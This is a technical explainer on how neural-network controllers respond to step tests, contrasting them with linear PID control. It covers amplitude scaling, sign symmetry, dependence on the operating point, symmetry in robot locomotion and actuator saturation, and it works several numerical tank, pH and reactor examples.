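# How a neural-network controller's response depends on the size, direction and history of a step

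## What a step test measures, and why one is enough for a linear controller

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions. For example, it might read the level in a water tank every two seconds and set the voltage of the pump that fills it. Control engineers call the physical process under control, here the tank and its pump, the plant, and the target value for the measurement the setpoint. Most industrial controllers follow a short formula with two or three adjustable numbers, but researchers also train neural networks to do the job. A standard way to examine either kind is a step test, in which engineers suddenly change an input, hold it at its new value and record the response. One such test is enough to predict the results of all the others for the short formula, but it may not be for a neural network. The network's response to a large step can differ from a scaled-up copy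 of its response to a small one, its response to a step down need not mirror its response to a step up, and the same step can have a different effect depending on what happened before it.

The short formula is usually PID control, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative. All three terms work on the error, which is the setpoint minus the measurement. The proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term to the accumulated past error, and the derivative term to a straight-line forecast of future error (Åström and Hägglund, 2019). A 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper found that 97% of the regulatory ones used PID (quoted in Åström and Murray, *Feedback Systems*, 2020). The figure is old, but it suggests how much engineers' testing habits developed around linear controllers.

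### What the test records

In a closed loop, each action of the controller changes the next measurement, which changes the next action. In an open loop, the measurement no longer affects the controller's action. Robbins, in *Open Loop Testing Process Response*, describes the usual way to test a plant on its own. The operator switches the controller to manual, so that nothing corrects the output while the plant responds. Some plants can't be left like this for long. The base of a distillation column, for instance, will eventually overflow or run empty unless the operator steps in.

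Control Guru's *Process Gain Is The How Far Variable* describes an open-loop test on a simulated heat exchanger, in which a valve admits cooling liquid. When the signal to the valve rises from 39% to 42%, the temperature of the outgoing liquid falls from 140 °C to about 138.4 °C. The plant's steady gain is the change in output divided by the change in input, which is −1.6/3, or roughly −0.53 °C per percent. It is negative because more cooling lowers the temperature.

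The gain does not describe the path between the two steady values, so engineers use a few more numbers for that. FBSwiki's *Linear Systems*, a companion page to Åström and Murray's textbook, defines rise time as the time the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, and settling time as the time after which it stays within 5% of that value. Overshoot is how far the output passes its final value, as a percentage. When the step is a change of setpoint in a closed loop, engineers also measure the steady error, the gap between setpoint and measurement after the loop has settled.

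### From one step to every input

A system is linear if it obeys superposition, which the lecture notes *Linear systems* split into homogeneity and additivity. Homogeneity means that multiplying the input by any number, including a negative one, multiplies the output by the same number. Additivity means that the response to the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate responses. Time invariance is a separate property. It means that the same input applied an hour later produces the same output an hour later. A rocket that burns fuel is linear but not time-invariant, because the same thrust accelerates it more as it gets lighter.

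With these properties one step response is enough. Write h(t) for the output at time t after a step of size 1, with the system at rest beforehand. By homogeneity, a step of size a gives a·h(t). By time invariance, the same step at a later time s gives a·h(t − s). A short pulse is a step up followed by an equal step down, so by additivity its response is the difference of two shifted copies of h. Any input at all is, as closely as one likes, a staircase of small steps, and the response to the staircase is

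y(t) = a₁·h(t − t₁) + a₂·h(t − t₂) + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the sizes of the steps and t₁, t₂ and so on their times. For a digital controller, which receives one number per sampling period, the staircase is not even an approximation. For smooth inputs the sum becomes an integral, and *Process Models*, a chapter from Åström and Hägglund's textbook on PID control, gives it in that form.

For this argument to hold, the recording must be free of noise, since the sum copies any error in h into every prediction, and it must run for as long as the predictions do. The system must also start from rest, or its response to earlier inputs will mix with its response to the step. Each h describes only one input channel, so a controller that receives both a setpoint and a level needs one test for each, and the two responses then add.

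A rule whose graph is a straight line may not be linear in the mathematical sense. If u = 2e + 3, where e is the error and u the action, doubling e from 1 to 2 raises u from 5 to 7, not to 10. Mathematicians call such a rule affine. Engineers normally plot step responses as changes from the starting values, which removes the constant.

### A tank worked in numbers

*Process Models* uses a well-stirred tank as its first example. Liquid flows through a tank of volume V at a rate q. The input u is the concentration of the inflow and the output y is the concentration in the tank, so a mass balance gives V·dy/dt = q(u − y). For a tank of 100 litres and a flow of 10 litres a minute, the time constant V/q is 10 minutes, and the response to a unit step is h(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10), with t in minutes. All values below are changes from a starting concentration, so they can be negative. Only the first column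 of responses needs an experiment.

| Minutes | Step of 1 | Step of 5 | Step of −1 | Step of 1, then 2 more at minute 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 3.16 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 4.32 | −0.86 | 2.13 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 4.75 | −0.95 | 2.68 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 4.97 | −0.99 | 2.96 |
| Final | 1 | 5 | −1 | 3 |

The entry 2.13 is h(20) + 2·h(10), or 0.865 + 1.264. Solving the equation directly gives the same result. At minute 10 the tank is at 0.632 and approaching 3, a gap of 2.368. Ten minutes later the gap has shrunk by a factor of e to 0.871, so the tank is at 2.129. Each of the single steps has a rise time of 22 minutes and a settling time of 30 minutes, regardless of its size or sign.

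Each of the last three columns relies on a prediction that can fail for a learned controller. The step of 5 relies on amplitude scaling, meaning that a step five times as large gives a response five times as large at every moment. The step of −1 relies on sign symmetry, meaning that reversing the step only reverses the response. The final column assumes that the second step contributes the same response it would have if the system had started from rest. A linear system can still have memory. The tank is still filling from the first step when the second arrives, but the remaining effect of the first step adds to the effect of the second without changing it.

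### What changes when the controller is a network

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes each total through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Without the activation function, the whole network would be an affine function of its inputs, however many layers it had.

The two activation functions that matter most for controllers are ReLU and tanh. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Engineers call this levelling off saturation.

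An ordinary network computes its action from its current inputs alone. A recurrent network also carries a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so identical measurements can lead to different actions. In some recurrent networks, even the final action after a step depends on how the input got there, which is a form of hysteresis.

Weights and biases often come from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The network acts on a plant or a simulation of one and receives a numerical reward after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020) translate the vocabulary for engineers: the agent is the controller, the environment is the plant, and the policy is the rule that picks the action. One of their rewards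 is minus the distance between the measurement and the setpoint. Such a reward doesn't depend on whether the network obeys superposition, and a network that violates it may control better as a result.

### Local gain

Even so, small tests on a network tend to look linear. A controller's local gain is the ratio of output change to input change for a very small step from a given operating point, which is the slope of its graph there. For the rule u = 2e + e², the slope at e = 0 is 2. A step of 0.01 from there changes the action by 0.0201, which is 0.5% more than a linear controller of gain 2 would give. A step of 0.1 gives 0.21, which is 5% more, and a step of 1 gives 3 instead of 2. At e = 1 the slope is 4, so a step of 0.01 has about twice the effect it has at e = 0.

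For any smooth rule with a nonzero slope, the departure from the straight line grows roughly with the square of the step, so as a share of the response it shrinks in proportion to the step. The same holds for a smooth controller with memory, as long as its internal state stays close to the equilibrium where the test began. A ReLU network has corners, but it is exactly affine between them, so the gain there is also constant for small enough steps. If the operating point is exactly on a corner, the slopes on the two sides can differ, and even the smallest steps up and down can then give different gains.

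If a step of 0.02 gives twice the response of a step of 0.01, that is therefore very weak evidence about how the controller responds to a step of 1, because nearly every controller would pass this test. Noise is another reason to use larger steps. *Process Models* recommends a step large enough to stand out from the noise but small enough for the behaviour to stay linear, and advises repeating the test at several amplitudes and operating points to find where the linear range ends.

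### The controller alone and the controller in its loop

A step response can describe the controller alone or the loop of controller and plant, and the two may look very different. Suppose a proportional controller of gain 4 runs the stirred tank. When the controller is tested alone, a unit step in the error makes its output jump instantly to 4. In the loop, a unit step in the setpoint makes the concentration rise with a time constant of 2 minutes and settle at 0.8. A steady error of 0.2 remains because the controller's output would be zero if the error were zero. The lecture notes *PI control* derive this error as 1/(1 + k) for a controller of gain k on a plant like this one.

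An integrator removes steady-state error by adding up the error over time and making the controller's output depend on the running total. With the plant disconnected, a constant error makes the output grow without end. In the loop, the growing output moves the plant until the error is gone. Bernhardsson and Åström give a short proof in *Control System Design* that if every signal settles to a constant, the error must settle to zero, because any other constant would keep the total growing and the output could not have settled. The proof doesn't use the plant's equations, so it also covers nonlinear plants, but it does assume that the loop settles.

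Learned controllers do not acquire this property automatically. On a simulated heating and ventilation system, Spielberg and colleagues found a persistent offset after setpoint changes with a network that had no running total among its inputs. Longer training episodes did not remove the offset, but a different reward largely did. Supplying the total is not always enough either. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, gave it to a network and trained on a single simulated tank. The network reached its setpoints by matching its gains to that one simulation and made no use of the total. It used the total only when they varied the simulated plant during training. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the integrator outside the network. For a chemical reactor, an ordinary proportional-integral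 controller drives the valve opening towards the value that the network computes. The integrator removes the gap between the two, but it cannot correct a poor value from the network.

The plant may also violate superposition. In the tanks of Zhang and colleagues, water leaves through a hole at a rate proportional to the square root of the level. If we choose units so that the outflow equals this square root, inflows of 1, 2 and 3 hold the level at 1, 4 and 9. Raising the inflow from 2 to 3 therefore raises the level by 5, while lowering it from 2 to 1 lowers the level by 3. In pH control, the nonlinearity comes from the titration curve, the graph of pH against the amount of acid or base added. For strong acids and bases, this curve is extremely steep near neutral and flat elsewhere. According to ISA, the International Society of Automation, the process gain can change by seven orders of magnitude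 in that region, though carbon dioxide absorbed from the air reduces this to three.

So an odd step response in a closed loop does not by itself show that the controller is at fault. Control Guru, a website for control practitioners, shows a heat exchanger under one fixed proportional-integral controller, which is linear. A setpoint step from 140 to 155 °C produces no overshoot, but an equal step from 170 to 185 °C produces a clear overshoot and some oscillation. In the pH experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the effects of the plant and the controller are harder to separate. One of their networks responded slowly at high setpoints, where the plant's gain is low, but a second network, trained starting from a simple hand-written controller, did better on the same plant.

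Two arrangements can separate the network's effects from the plant's. Because a network is software, one can feed it a step with no plant attached and record its actions. Or one can pair it with a plant known to be linear. Spielberg and colleagues did this, for other reasons, when they trained a ReLU network on a simulated paper machine whose moisture reading is 0.6 times the previous reading plus 0.05 times the previous steam flow. If the response to a step of 5 in that loop is not five times the response to a step of 1, the cause is the network or the limits on the steam valve.

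## Scaling with size and mirroring with direction are separate properties

Comparing a step of 5 with a step of 1 tests only part of superposition. A controller can pass that test at every size and still respond three times as strongly to a step up as to a step down. Write f for the rule that turns a controller's inputs into its action, leaving memory aside for now. Amplitude scaling is the condition

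f(ax) = a·f(x) for every positive number a,

and sign symmetry is the condition

f(−x) = −f(x).

Mathematicians call scaling with size positive homogeneity and mirroring with direction oddness. The input x can be a single number, such as the error, or a list, such as a setpoint and a level, in which case ax multiplies every entry by a and −x reverses every entry's sign. Either property implies that f(0) is 0, because 0 is the only number equal to its own double or its own negative.

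With a single input, the two conditions together make a rule linear. If we know the response to a step of 1, scaling gives the response to every positive step, and sign symmetry gives the response to every negative step. With two or more inputs, a rule can satisfy both conditions and still violate additivity. Each rule in this table is a small neural network. The median has two inputs, x and y, which step together here, and the other rules have one input, the error e.

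| Rule | Step of 1 | Step of 2 | Step of −1 | Scales | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e if e is positive, e if negative | 3 | 6 | −1 | Yes | No |
| 5·tanh(e) | 3.81 | 4.82 | −3.81 | No | Yes |
| median(x, y, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU(e) + ReLU(e − 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | No | No |

### ReLU networks without biases scale

For any positive a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). If all the biases of a ReLU network are zero, multiplying its inputs by a therefore multiplies the totals in every layer, and the output, by a. This does not hold for negative a, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. A zero-bias ReLU network with a single input has just two gains, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves this for networks of any depth.

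To measure how far a rule is from mirroring, split it into an odd part and an even part:

odd part = (f(x) − f(−x))/2, even part = (f(x) + f(−x))/2.

The odd and even parts add up to f(x), and the rule mirrors exactly when the even part is zero. Two steps of equal size, one up and one down, are enough to measure both parts at that size. The first rule in the table is 2e + |e|, which gives 3 for e = 1 and −1 for e = −1, so its odd part is 2 and its even part is 1 at that size.

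For a bias-free network with one hidden layer, the split takes one line of algebra. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, as one can check for a positive and a negative z. If hidden unit number i has input weights wᵢ and output weight vᵢ, then

f(x) = Σ vᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x) = ½ Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x) + ½ Σ vᵢ|wᵢ·x|.

The first sum on the right is linear, and therefore odd. The second is a weighted sum of absolute values, and therefore even. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, use this split to prove that the only odd functions such a network can compute are linear. So if the network mirrors for every input, it obeys superposition. Mirroring for one pair of opposite steps isn't enough to show this. For example, an even part of |x| − |y| is zero when x and y step by the same amount, but not when only one of them moves.

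The same restriction affects training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham considered data in which every example has a mirrored partner, with both the input and the correct answer reversed in sign. Starting from small weights, a bias-free network with one hidden layer then learns in almost the same way as a linear network, at half the speed, and ends at the best linear fit. Their result concerns networks that learn from correct answers, not from rewards, but it suggests that mirrored data can remove the nonlinearity that was the reason for using a network.

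### Tanh networks without biases mirror

A bias-free tanh network, by contrast, mirrors with direction but does not scale with size. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of the inputs reverses the sign of every number inside the network, including the output. But tanh levels off, so the response to a step of 2 in the table is only 1.27 times the response to a step of 1.

Researchers who use these networks for prediction often regard the symmetry as a defect. An echo state network is a recurrent network in which only the output weights are trained. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026), a tutorial, explains that without biases, reversing the sign of such a network's hidden state reverses the sign of everything it does next. A network that can reproduce a physical system's behaviour can therefore also produce the mirror image, even if the real system never behaves that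 way. The usual remedy is to add biases, but small ones may not be enough. In *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks* (2020), adding a constant b to the output changed the exact reversal into y(−r) = −y(r) + 2b, where r is the hidden state and y the output. Given inverted data, the network made perturbed predictions that still stayed in the mirror image.

### A rule can scale and mirror without being linear

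The median of x, y and 0 is whichever of x and y is closer to zero if they have the same sign, and zero if they have opposite signs. Doubling both inputs doubles the median, and changing the sign of both changes its sign. But the median is not additive, because a step of 1 in x or y alone gives 0, while a step of 1 in both gives 1.

Such a rule could be useful if x and y are readings of the same error from two sensors, because the controller would act only when the sensors agree about the direction. An engineer who tested one channel at a time would see no response to a step of any size in either direction, and would conclude that the controller was switched off.

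A bias-free ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute the median. Zhang, Saxe and Latham give an odd, nonlinear function of this type,

g(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(−y)),

and the median is x − g(x, y). For x = 3 and y = 2, g is 1 and the median is 2. For x = 1 and y = −1, g is 1 and the median is 0.

A second hidden layer thus allows something that is impossible with one. In *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved that two hidden layers are also enough to reproduce any deeper ReLU network exactly, provided the layers can be as wide as necessary. Hertrich and three other colleagues had earlier conjectured that the necessary depth grows with the number of inputs.

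### Biases usually destroy both properties

The last rule in the table has one bias, the −1 inside its second ReLU. Its gain is 0 for negative errors, 1 for errors between 0 and 1, and 2 above that, so doubling a step from 1 to 2 triples the response. A rule with biases can still respond symmetrically to positive and negative errors. For example, ReLU(e + 1) − ReLU(e − 1) − 1 follows the error between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range. It mirrors because its biases balance, but there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such a balance.

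For very large inputs, a ReLU network's response is nearly proportional to its input. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) states that, for any ReLU network N, multiplying the input by c gives c times the output of the same network with all its biases divided by c. When c is large, the divided biases have little effect. In the table's last rule, doubling a step from 10 to 20 raises the response from 19 to 39, a factor of 2.05, and doubling from 100 to 200 gives a factor of 2.005. This is of little practical use, because a real level or flow has a limited range and may never get far enough from zero.

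The identity also implies that if N already scales, dividing its biases by any c, however large, leaves its output unchanged, and so does setting them to zero. Biases are therefore never necessary for computing a rule that scales. Together with the theorem of Brunck and colleagues, this means that bias-free networks with two hidden layers can compute every ReLU rule that scales, whether or not it also mirrors.

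### A plant does not run at the network's zero

So far every step has started from an input of zero. A plant rarely runs there. A network that receives a level of 10 cm and a setpoint of 10 cm is in steady operation with inputs (10, 10), and a step test measures the change

f(x₀ + d) − f(x₀),

where x₀ is the operating point and d is the step. A rule can scale and mirror around zero without this difference doing either.

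The function 5·tanh(e) mirrors around zero, but its response to steps from e = 1 is not symmetric. A step up of 1 raises the action by 1.01, while a step down of 1 lowers it by 3.81. The median rule is also asymmetric when both inputs start at 5. Lowering x by 1 lowers the action by 1, but raising x by 1 leaves it unchanged because y is then the middle number.

A bias-free network starting from a nonzero input x₀ responds to a step d as a network with biases would. Its first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W, and W(x₀ + d) = Wd + Wx₀. The term Wx₀ stays constant during the test, so it acts as a bias.

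Where zero lies also depends on the units. A bias-free network scales around the freezing point of water if its input temperatures are in degrees Celsius, and around absolute zero if they are in kelvins. Engineers often subtract the average of the training data from each input, which puts the network's zero at that average.

A designer can make the properties hold around the operating point by giving the network deviations from that point and adding the network's output to the action that holds the plant there. Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025) write their whole controller in this form in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, with an equilibrium state and its matching input as the reference. Each new setpoint has its own equilibrium, so the designer needs a model or table to supply the matching input. An error in that input shifts the controller's action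 by a constant.

### When the task itself is asymmetric

Sign symmetry may be undesirable even around the right operating point. In the tank from the previous section, which a pump fills and gravity drains, the inflow that holds a level steady is the square root of that level. A level of 4 needs an inflow of 2, a level of 7 needs 2.65 (0.65 more), and a level of 1 needs 1 (1 less). A sign-symmetric controller that receives only the setpoint and the level, as deviations from 4, would have to change the inflow by equal amounts in the two directions, so it would miss at least one of the setpoints. Giving the controller a running total of the error as well can solve this, because the total can settle at different values in the two directions.

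The volume can also rise and fall at different maximum rates. Suppose the pump can deliver at most 4. At a level of 1, where the outflow is 1, full power raises the volume at a rate of 3 and switching the pump off lowers it at a rate of 1. At a level of 9, where the outflow is 3, full power raises it at a rate of 1 and switching off lowers it at a rate of 3. A controller that uses the pump well should plan differently for a rise and a fall, and the difference should depend on the level.

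Some errors can also matter more than others. Ravasio and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pH-neutralisation plant, where the controller sets the flow of an alkaline base and measures the pH of the outgoing liquid every 15 seconds. They first trained a recurrent network to model the plant. Their controller sums two signals. One is a fixed linear feedback on deviations from the equilibrium, which guarantees stability and keeps flow and pH within limits as long as the plant starts close enough to the equilibrium. The other is a bounded correction from a second recurrent network, trained to reduce a loss the designer chooses.

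They based the main term of that loss on hydrogen-ion concentration, which is 10 to the power of minus the pH, because acid discharges do more environmental harm than alkaline ones. Relative to the target concentration, this term is 10 − 1 = 9 for an error of one pH unit on the acid side and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the same error on the alkaline side. In general, the term is 10^d times as large for an acid error of d units as for an alkaline error of the same size. The ratio is only 1.26 for an error of 0.1 units, so the loss is nearly symmetric close to the setpoint and very lopsided far from it.

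From every starting point in the published simulations, the trained controller pushed the pH above the target before letting it settle. On average over 20 simulated trajectories, acid deviations were 7.9% smaller than with a correction network trained on an ordinary tracking error. The plant and the method were the same in both cases, so the change of loss explains the difference. The effect is modest and was tested at only one setpoint in simulation, but this controller would fail a mirror test because of an asymmetry its designers intended.

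### When only the controller is asymmetric

Most walking robots, by contrast, have matching left and right sides. For them, mirroring means swapping the left and right joints and reversing sideways and turning motions. This operation replaces the minus sign in f(−x) = −f(x). If the floor, the motors and the reward favour neither side, any bias toward one side must come from training.

Such preferences are common. *PhoneBot* (2026) describes a low-cost humanoid that learned to keep its left foot in front and carry most of its weight on its right leg. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a robot trained without a symmetry term kicked mostly with one foot. When the ball lay on the other side, the robot first walked around it, which took longer.

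Researchers have three main ways to correct asymmetry in a controller. They add mirrored copies of the training data, penalise asymmetric actions, or build the network so that mirrored observations always produce mirrored actions. In *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the penalty and the built-in symmetry with an unconstrained network. They trained all three in simulation to make a Unitree G1 humanoid follow random walking and turning commands. They also measured mirror error, the difference between the network's action for an observation and its action for the mirrored observation, mirrored back.

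| Training | Velocity error (cm/s) | Mirror error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 16.4 | 0.31 |
| Penalty on asymmetry | 13.9 | 0.08 |
| Built-in symmetry | 9.9 | 0 |

The unconstrained robot took steps of 0.13 m with one foot and 0.25 m with the other. With the penalty, the step lengths were more alike, but the robot still tended to drift left. Part of the gain from built-in symmetry came from a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. When Nie and colleagues made only the controller symmetric, the velocity error was 11.1 cm/s.

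Results on a four-legged robot are less uniform. In *Beyond Topology*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network to control the Unitree Go2, five times each, and tested them on a figure of eight in simulation. Mirrored data reduced an ordinary network's velocity error only from 0.084 to 0.077 m/s, less than the variation between training runs. It helped more when one of the hip motors was dead, raising the average reward from 4.8 to 7.9. One network with built-in symmetry failed in three of its five runs, in which every simulated robot's body touched the ground within about a second. Another, which also followed the layout of the robot's joints, succeeded in all five and had the lowest error, 0.061 m/s. Its design differed from the ordinary network's in two ways, so its lower error cannot be attributed to symmetry alone.

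These methods can still be justified when a motor on one side dies because, as Wei and colleagues point out, the symmetry they require concerns probabilities. If left and right motors fail equally often during training, the task as a whole is still symmetric, and the correct response to a failure on the left mirrors the correct response to a failure on the right. This argument doesn't work for a robot whose left motor is always weaker.

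In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the Go2 on sideways and turning commands of one sign only, then gave it commands of the opposite sign. An ordinary network has no training data for that half of the range, but a network with built-in symmetry must respond with the mirrored gait.

### Symmetrising a finished controller

There is also a way to make an existing controller mirror without retraining it. Run the network twice, on x and on −x, and use

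g(x) = (f(x) − f(−x))/2.

This is the odd part of f described earlier, so its response mirrors exactly for any f. For a walking robot, the equivalent is to run the network on both the observation and its mirror image, mirror the second action back, and average the two actions.

Symmetrising a controller removes the even part of its response, whether that part is useful or harmful. It reduces 2e + |e| to the linear rule 2e, and it turns any bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer into a linear controller that an engineer could write as a short formula. It also removes any constant in the output, so the action that holds the plant at its operating point has to come from elsewhere. In the pH plant, the controller would lose its learned preference for the alkaline side.

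Symmetrising a controller by replacing f(x) with (f(x) − f(−x))/2 can weaken its response in the direction that already worked. The rule ReLU(e) + ReLU(e − 1) gives 1 and 3 for steps of 1 and 2, and 0 for negative steps. The symmetrised rule gives 0.5 and 1.5 for the same positive steps, and −0.5 and −1.5 for steps of −1 and −2. The response to positive steps has halved, and it still doesn't scale, because doubling the step from 1 to 2 triples the response. The formula also uses f(−x), which may be the controller's output for a situation that never occurred in training. If x is a raw level, the mirror image of 10 cm is −10 cm, so x should be the deviation from the operating point.

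A strictly symmetric controller without randomness also can't break ties. If a ball lies exactly in front of a robot whose posture is symmetric, the observation is its own mirror image, so the controller must treat both legs alike and can't choose a foot. For walking, Nie and colleagues give the network a clock signal that changes sign under mirroring, so that the legs can alternate.

If a task is symmetric in most places but not all, training a strictly symmetric controller can cause errors far from the exceptions. Chang, Park and colleagues studied this in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025), for methods that estimate each action's value, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a factor slightly below 1. They compared the real task with a version averaged over its mirror images,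 and proved that if the mismatch in a single step is at most δ, the values differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.1 in a few situations could therefore change values elsewhere by as much as 10. Typical errors may be much smaller than this upper limit, but in their grid-world example a strictly symmetric controller failed to learn.

To address this, they train two predictors of what happens next, one forced to be symmetric and one without that constraint. Where the predictions clearly disagree, the method switches to an unconstrained controller, and elsewhere it keeps the symmetric one. In their locomotion and manipulation tests, the method outperformed both strict symmetry and methods that relax the symmetry everywhere by the same amount.

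## How limits on the output make large steps differ from small ones

A pump has a top speed and a valve can't open more than fully, so no real controller satisfies amplitude scaling at every step size. If a pump can take at most 10 more volts and the controller adds 4 volts for a setpoint step of 1 cm, the controller can add 8 volts for a 2 cm step but not 12 volts for a 3 cm step. The equipment saturates, as tanh does, and a neural network can also saturate internally at step sizes unrelated to the equipment's limits.

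### Four places where a signal can level off

The actuator is the device that carries out the action, such as a pump, valve or motor, and it has physical limits. The University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* gives the examples of a motor that accepts 0 to 3 volts and a car whose steering turns at most 30 degrees each way. Many actuators are also limited in how fast they can move.

Controllers often clip the action in software as well, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Others end in a tanh layer and scale its range of −1 to 1 to fit the actuator. A network's hidden units, between its inputs and its output layer, may also use tanh or the sigmoid, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

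Clipping and tanh have the same limits but respond differently to smaller steps. Both rules in this table have a gain of 2 for very small errors and a limit of 1.

| Step in the error e | 2e, clipped at 1 | tanh(2e) | Local gain of tanh(2e) after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.197 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.003 |

With clipping, the response is exactly proportional to the step up to 0.5, and any larger step gives the same response as 0.5. With tanh, the response grows less than proportionally even for small steps. A step of 1 is ten times as large as a step of 0.1, but its response is only 4.9 times as large.

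Designers accept this curvature because it helps training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust each weight according to how a small change in the action would affect the reward. When the software clips an action, a small change beyond the limit doesn't affect the reward, so it can't guide the adjustment. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) gives this reason for using tanh in all five of the learning algorithms it compares on an underwater robot. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that one type of network often failed to train without tanh because too many of its actions landed on the limits.

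The learning signal through tanh can still be very weak. For an action a between −1 and 1, the slope of tanh is 1 − a². *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) gives this slope as 0.19 at an action of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99. The slope also multiplies the controller's local gain, so a tanh controller near its limit responds weakly to small steps and gets little signal to learn from.

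### Less room in one direction than the other

A tanh rule gives equal and opposite responses to equal and opposite steps only if they start where its output is zero, as the earlier steps of 5·tanh(e) from e = 1 illustrated. Suppose a bias in the network, or the output needed to hold the plant at its setpoint, shifts the rule to u = tanh(2e + 0.5). At zero error the output is 0.46. A step of 1 raises it to 0.99, a change of 0.52, while a step of −1 lowers it to −0.91, a change of −1.37. The downward response is 2.6 times as large because the output starts closer to its upper limit.

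The asymmetry depends on the size of the step. Steps of 0.1 and −0.1 change the output by 0.142 and −0.171, a ratio of only 1.2, so a mirror test with small steps would miss most of the asymmetry. Clipping also makes the asymmetry depend on step size. A pump running at 90% of full power can increase its power by 10 percentage points or reduce it by 90, so its responses to equal steps up and down mirror each other if the steps need a change of 5 points, but not if they need 30.

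### A gain that depends on amplitude

Long before they trained networks, engineers analysed saturation by treating the limit as a gain that gets smaller as the signal gets larger. The describing function defines this gain precisely for sine waves. When a sine wave of amplitude A passes through a clipping rule, the output has the same period but flattened tops. It is the sum of a sine wave at the original frequency and sine waves at higher frequencies. The describing function N(A) is the amplitude of the output's sine wave at the original frequency, divided by A.

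For a rule with slope 1 and limit T, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems with Nonlinear Functions* (2010) derives

N(A) = (2/π)·[arcsin(T/A) + (T/A)·√(1 − (T/A)²)] when A is larger than T,

and N(A) = 1 otherwise. With a limit of 1, the equivalent gain is 0.61 at amplitude 2, 0.25 at amplitude 5 and 0.13 at amplitude 10. A constant input of 2 gives a ratio of only 0.5, because a sine wave spends part of each cycle inside the limits and a constant input of 2 does not.

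The method ignores the faster waves, so it works best when the plant responds too slowly to pass them on. It also assumes that the loop is oscillating steadily, so it can't predict the response to a single step, but it can predict whether a disturbance will end in a lasting oscillation. MIT OpenCourseWare analyses a plant that would start to oscillate if the controller's gain were above 0.56. The controller has a gain of 1 for small signals, so even a slight disturbance grows. As the oscillation grows beyond the limit, the equivalent gain falls until it reaches 0.56 at an amplitude of 2.2, and the oscillation continues at that size. A larger oscillation would shrink to the same amplitude, because its equivalent gain would be lower. So in this loop the final oscillation doesn't depend on the size of the step that started it.

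### When a larger step changes stable to unstable

Saturation limits the damage in that example because too much gain was the problem. Some plants need a minimum gain. In a chemical reactor that gives off heat, for example, a rise in temperature can speed up the reaction, which raises the temperature further. A simple model of such a plant is

x′ = x + u + d,

where x is the deviation from the desired temperature, x′ its rate of change, u the heating or cooling and d an outside heat load. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. Let the controller be u = −2x, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, and let x start at 0.

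As long as x stays below 0.5, the action is within its limits and the equation becomes x′ = −x + d. A load step of 0.4 therefore makes x rise to 0.4 and stay there, with an action of −0.8. A load step of 0.6 would need an action of −1.2, but the limit is −1. The action reaches that limit when x reaches 0.5, while x is still rising at a rate of 0.1, and the temperature then runs away.

| Time | Load 0.4 | Load 0.4, scaled up by 1.5 | Load 0.6 |
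|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.87 |

Until time 1.79 the two responses are exactly proportional, so an engineer who stopped recording at 1.5 would conclude that the loop was linear and safe. Recovery also depends on the starting state. If x is already 0.7 when the load of 0.4 arrives, full cooling can't bring it back, since 0.7 − 1 + 0.4 is positive. A loop's region of attraction is the set of states from which it recovers.

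Raising the gain increases the largest load the loop can hold, but no controller with this actuator can hold a load of more than 1. With a gain of k, the largest load is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for a gain of 2 and 0.9 for a gain of 10. Replacing the clipped rule with −tanh(2x) lowers the largest load from 0.5 to about 0.27, so the load of 0.4 now causes a runaway too. The limits and the gain for small deviations are the same, but tanh starts to flatten before it reaches the limits.

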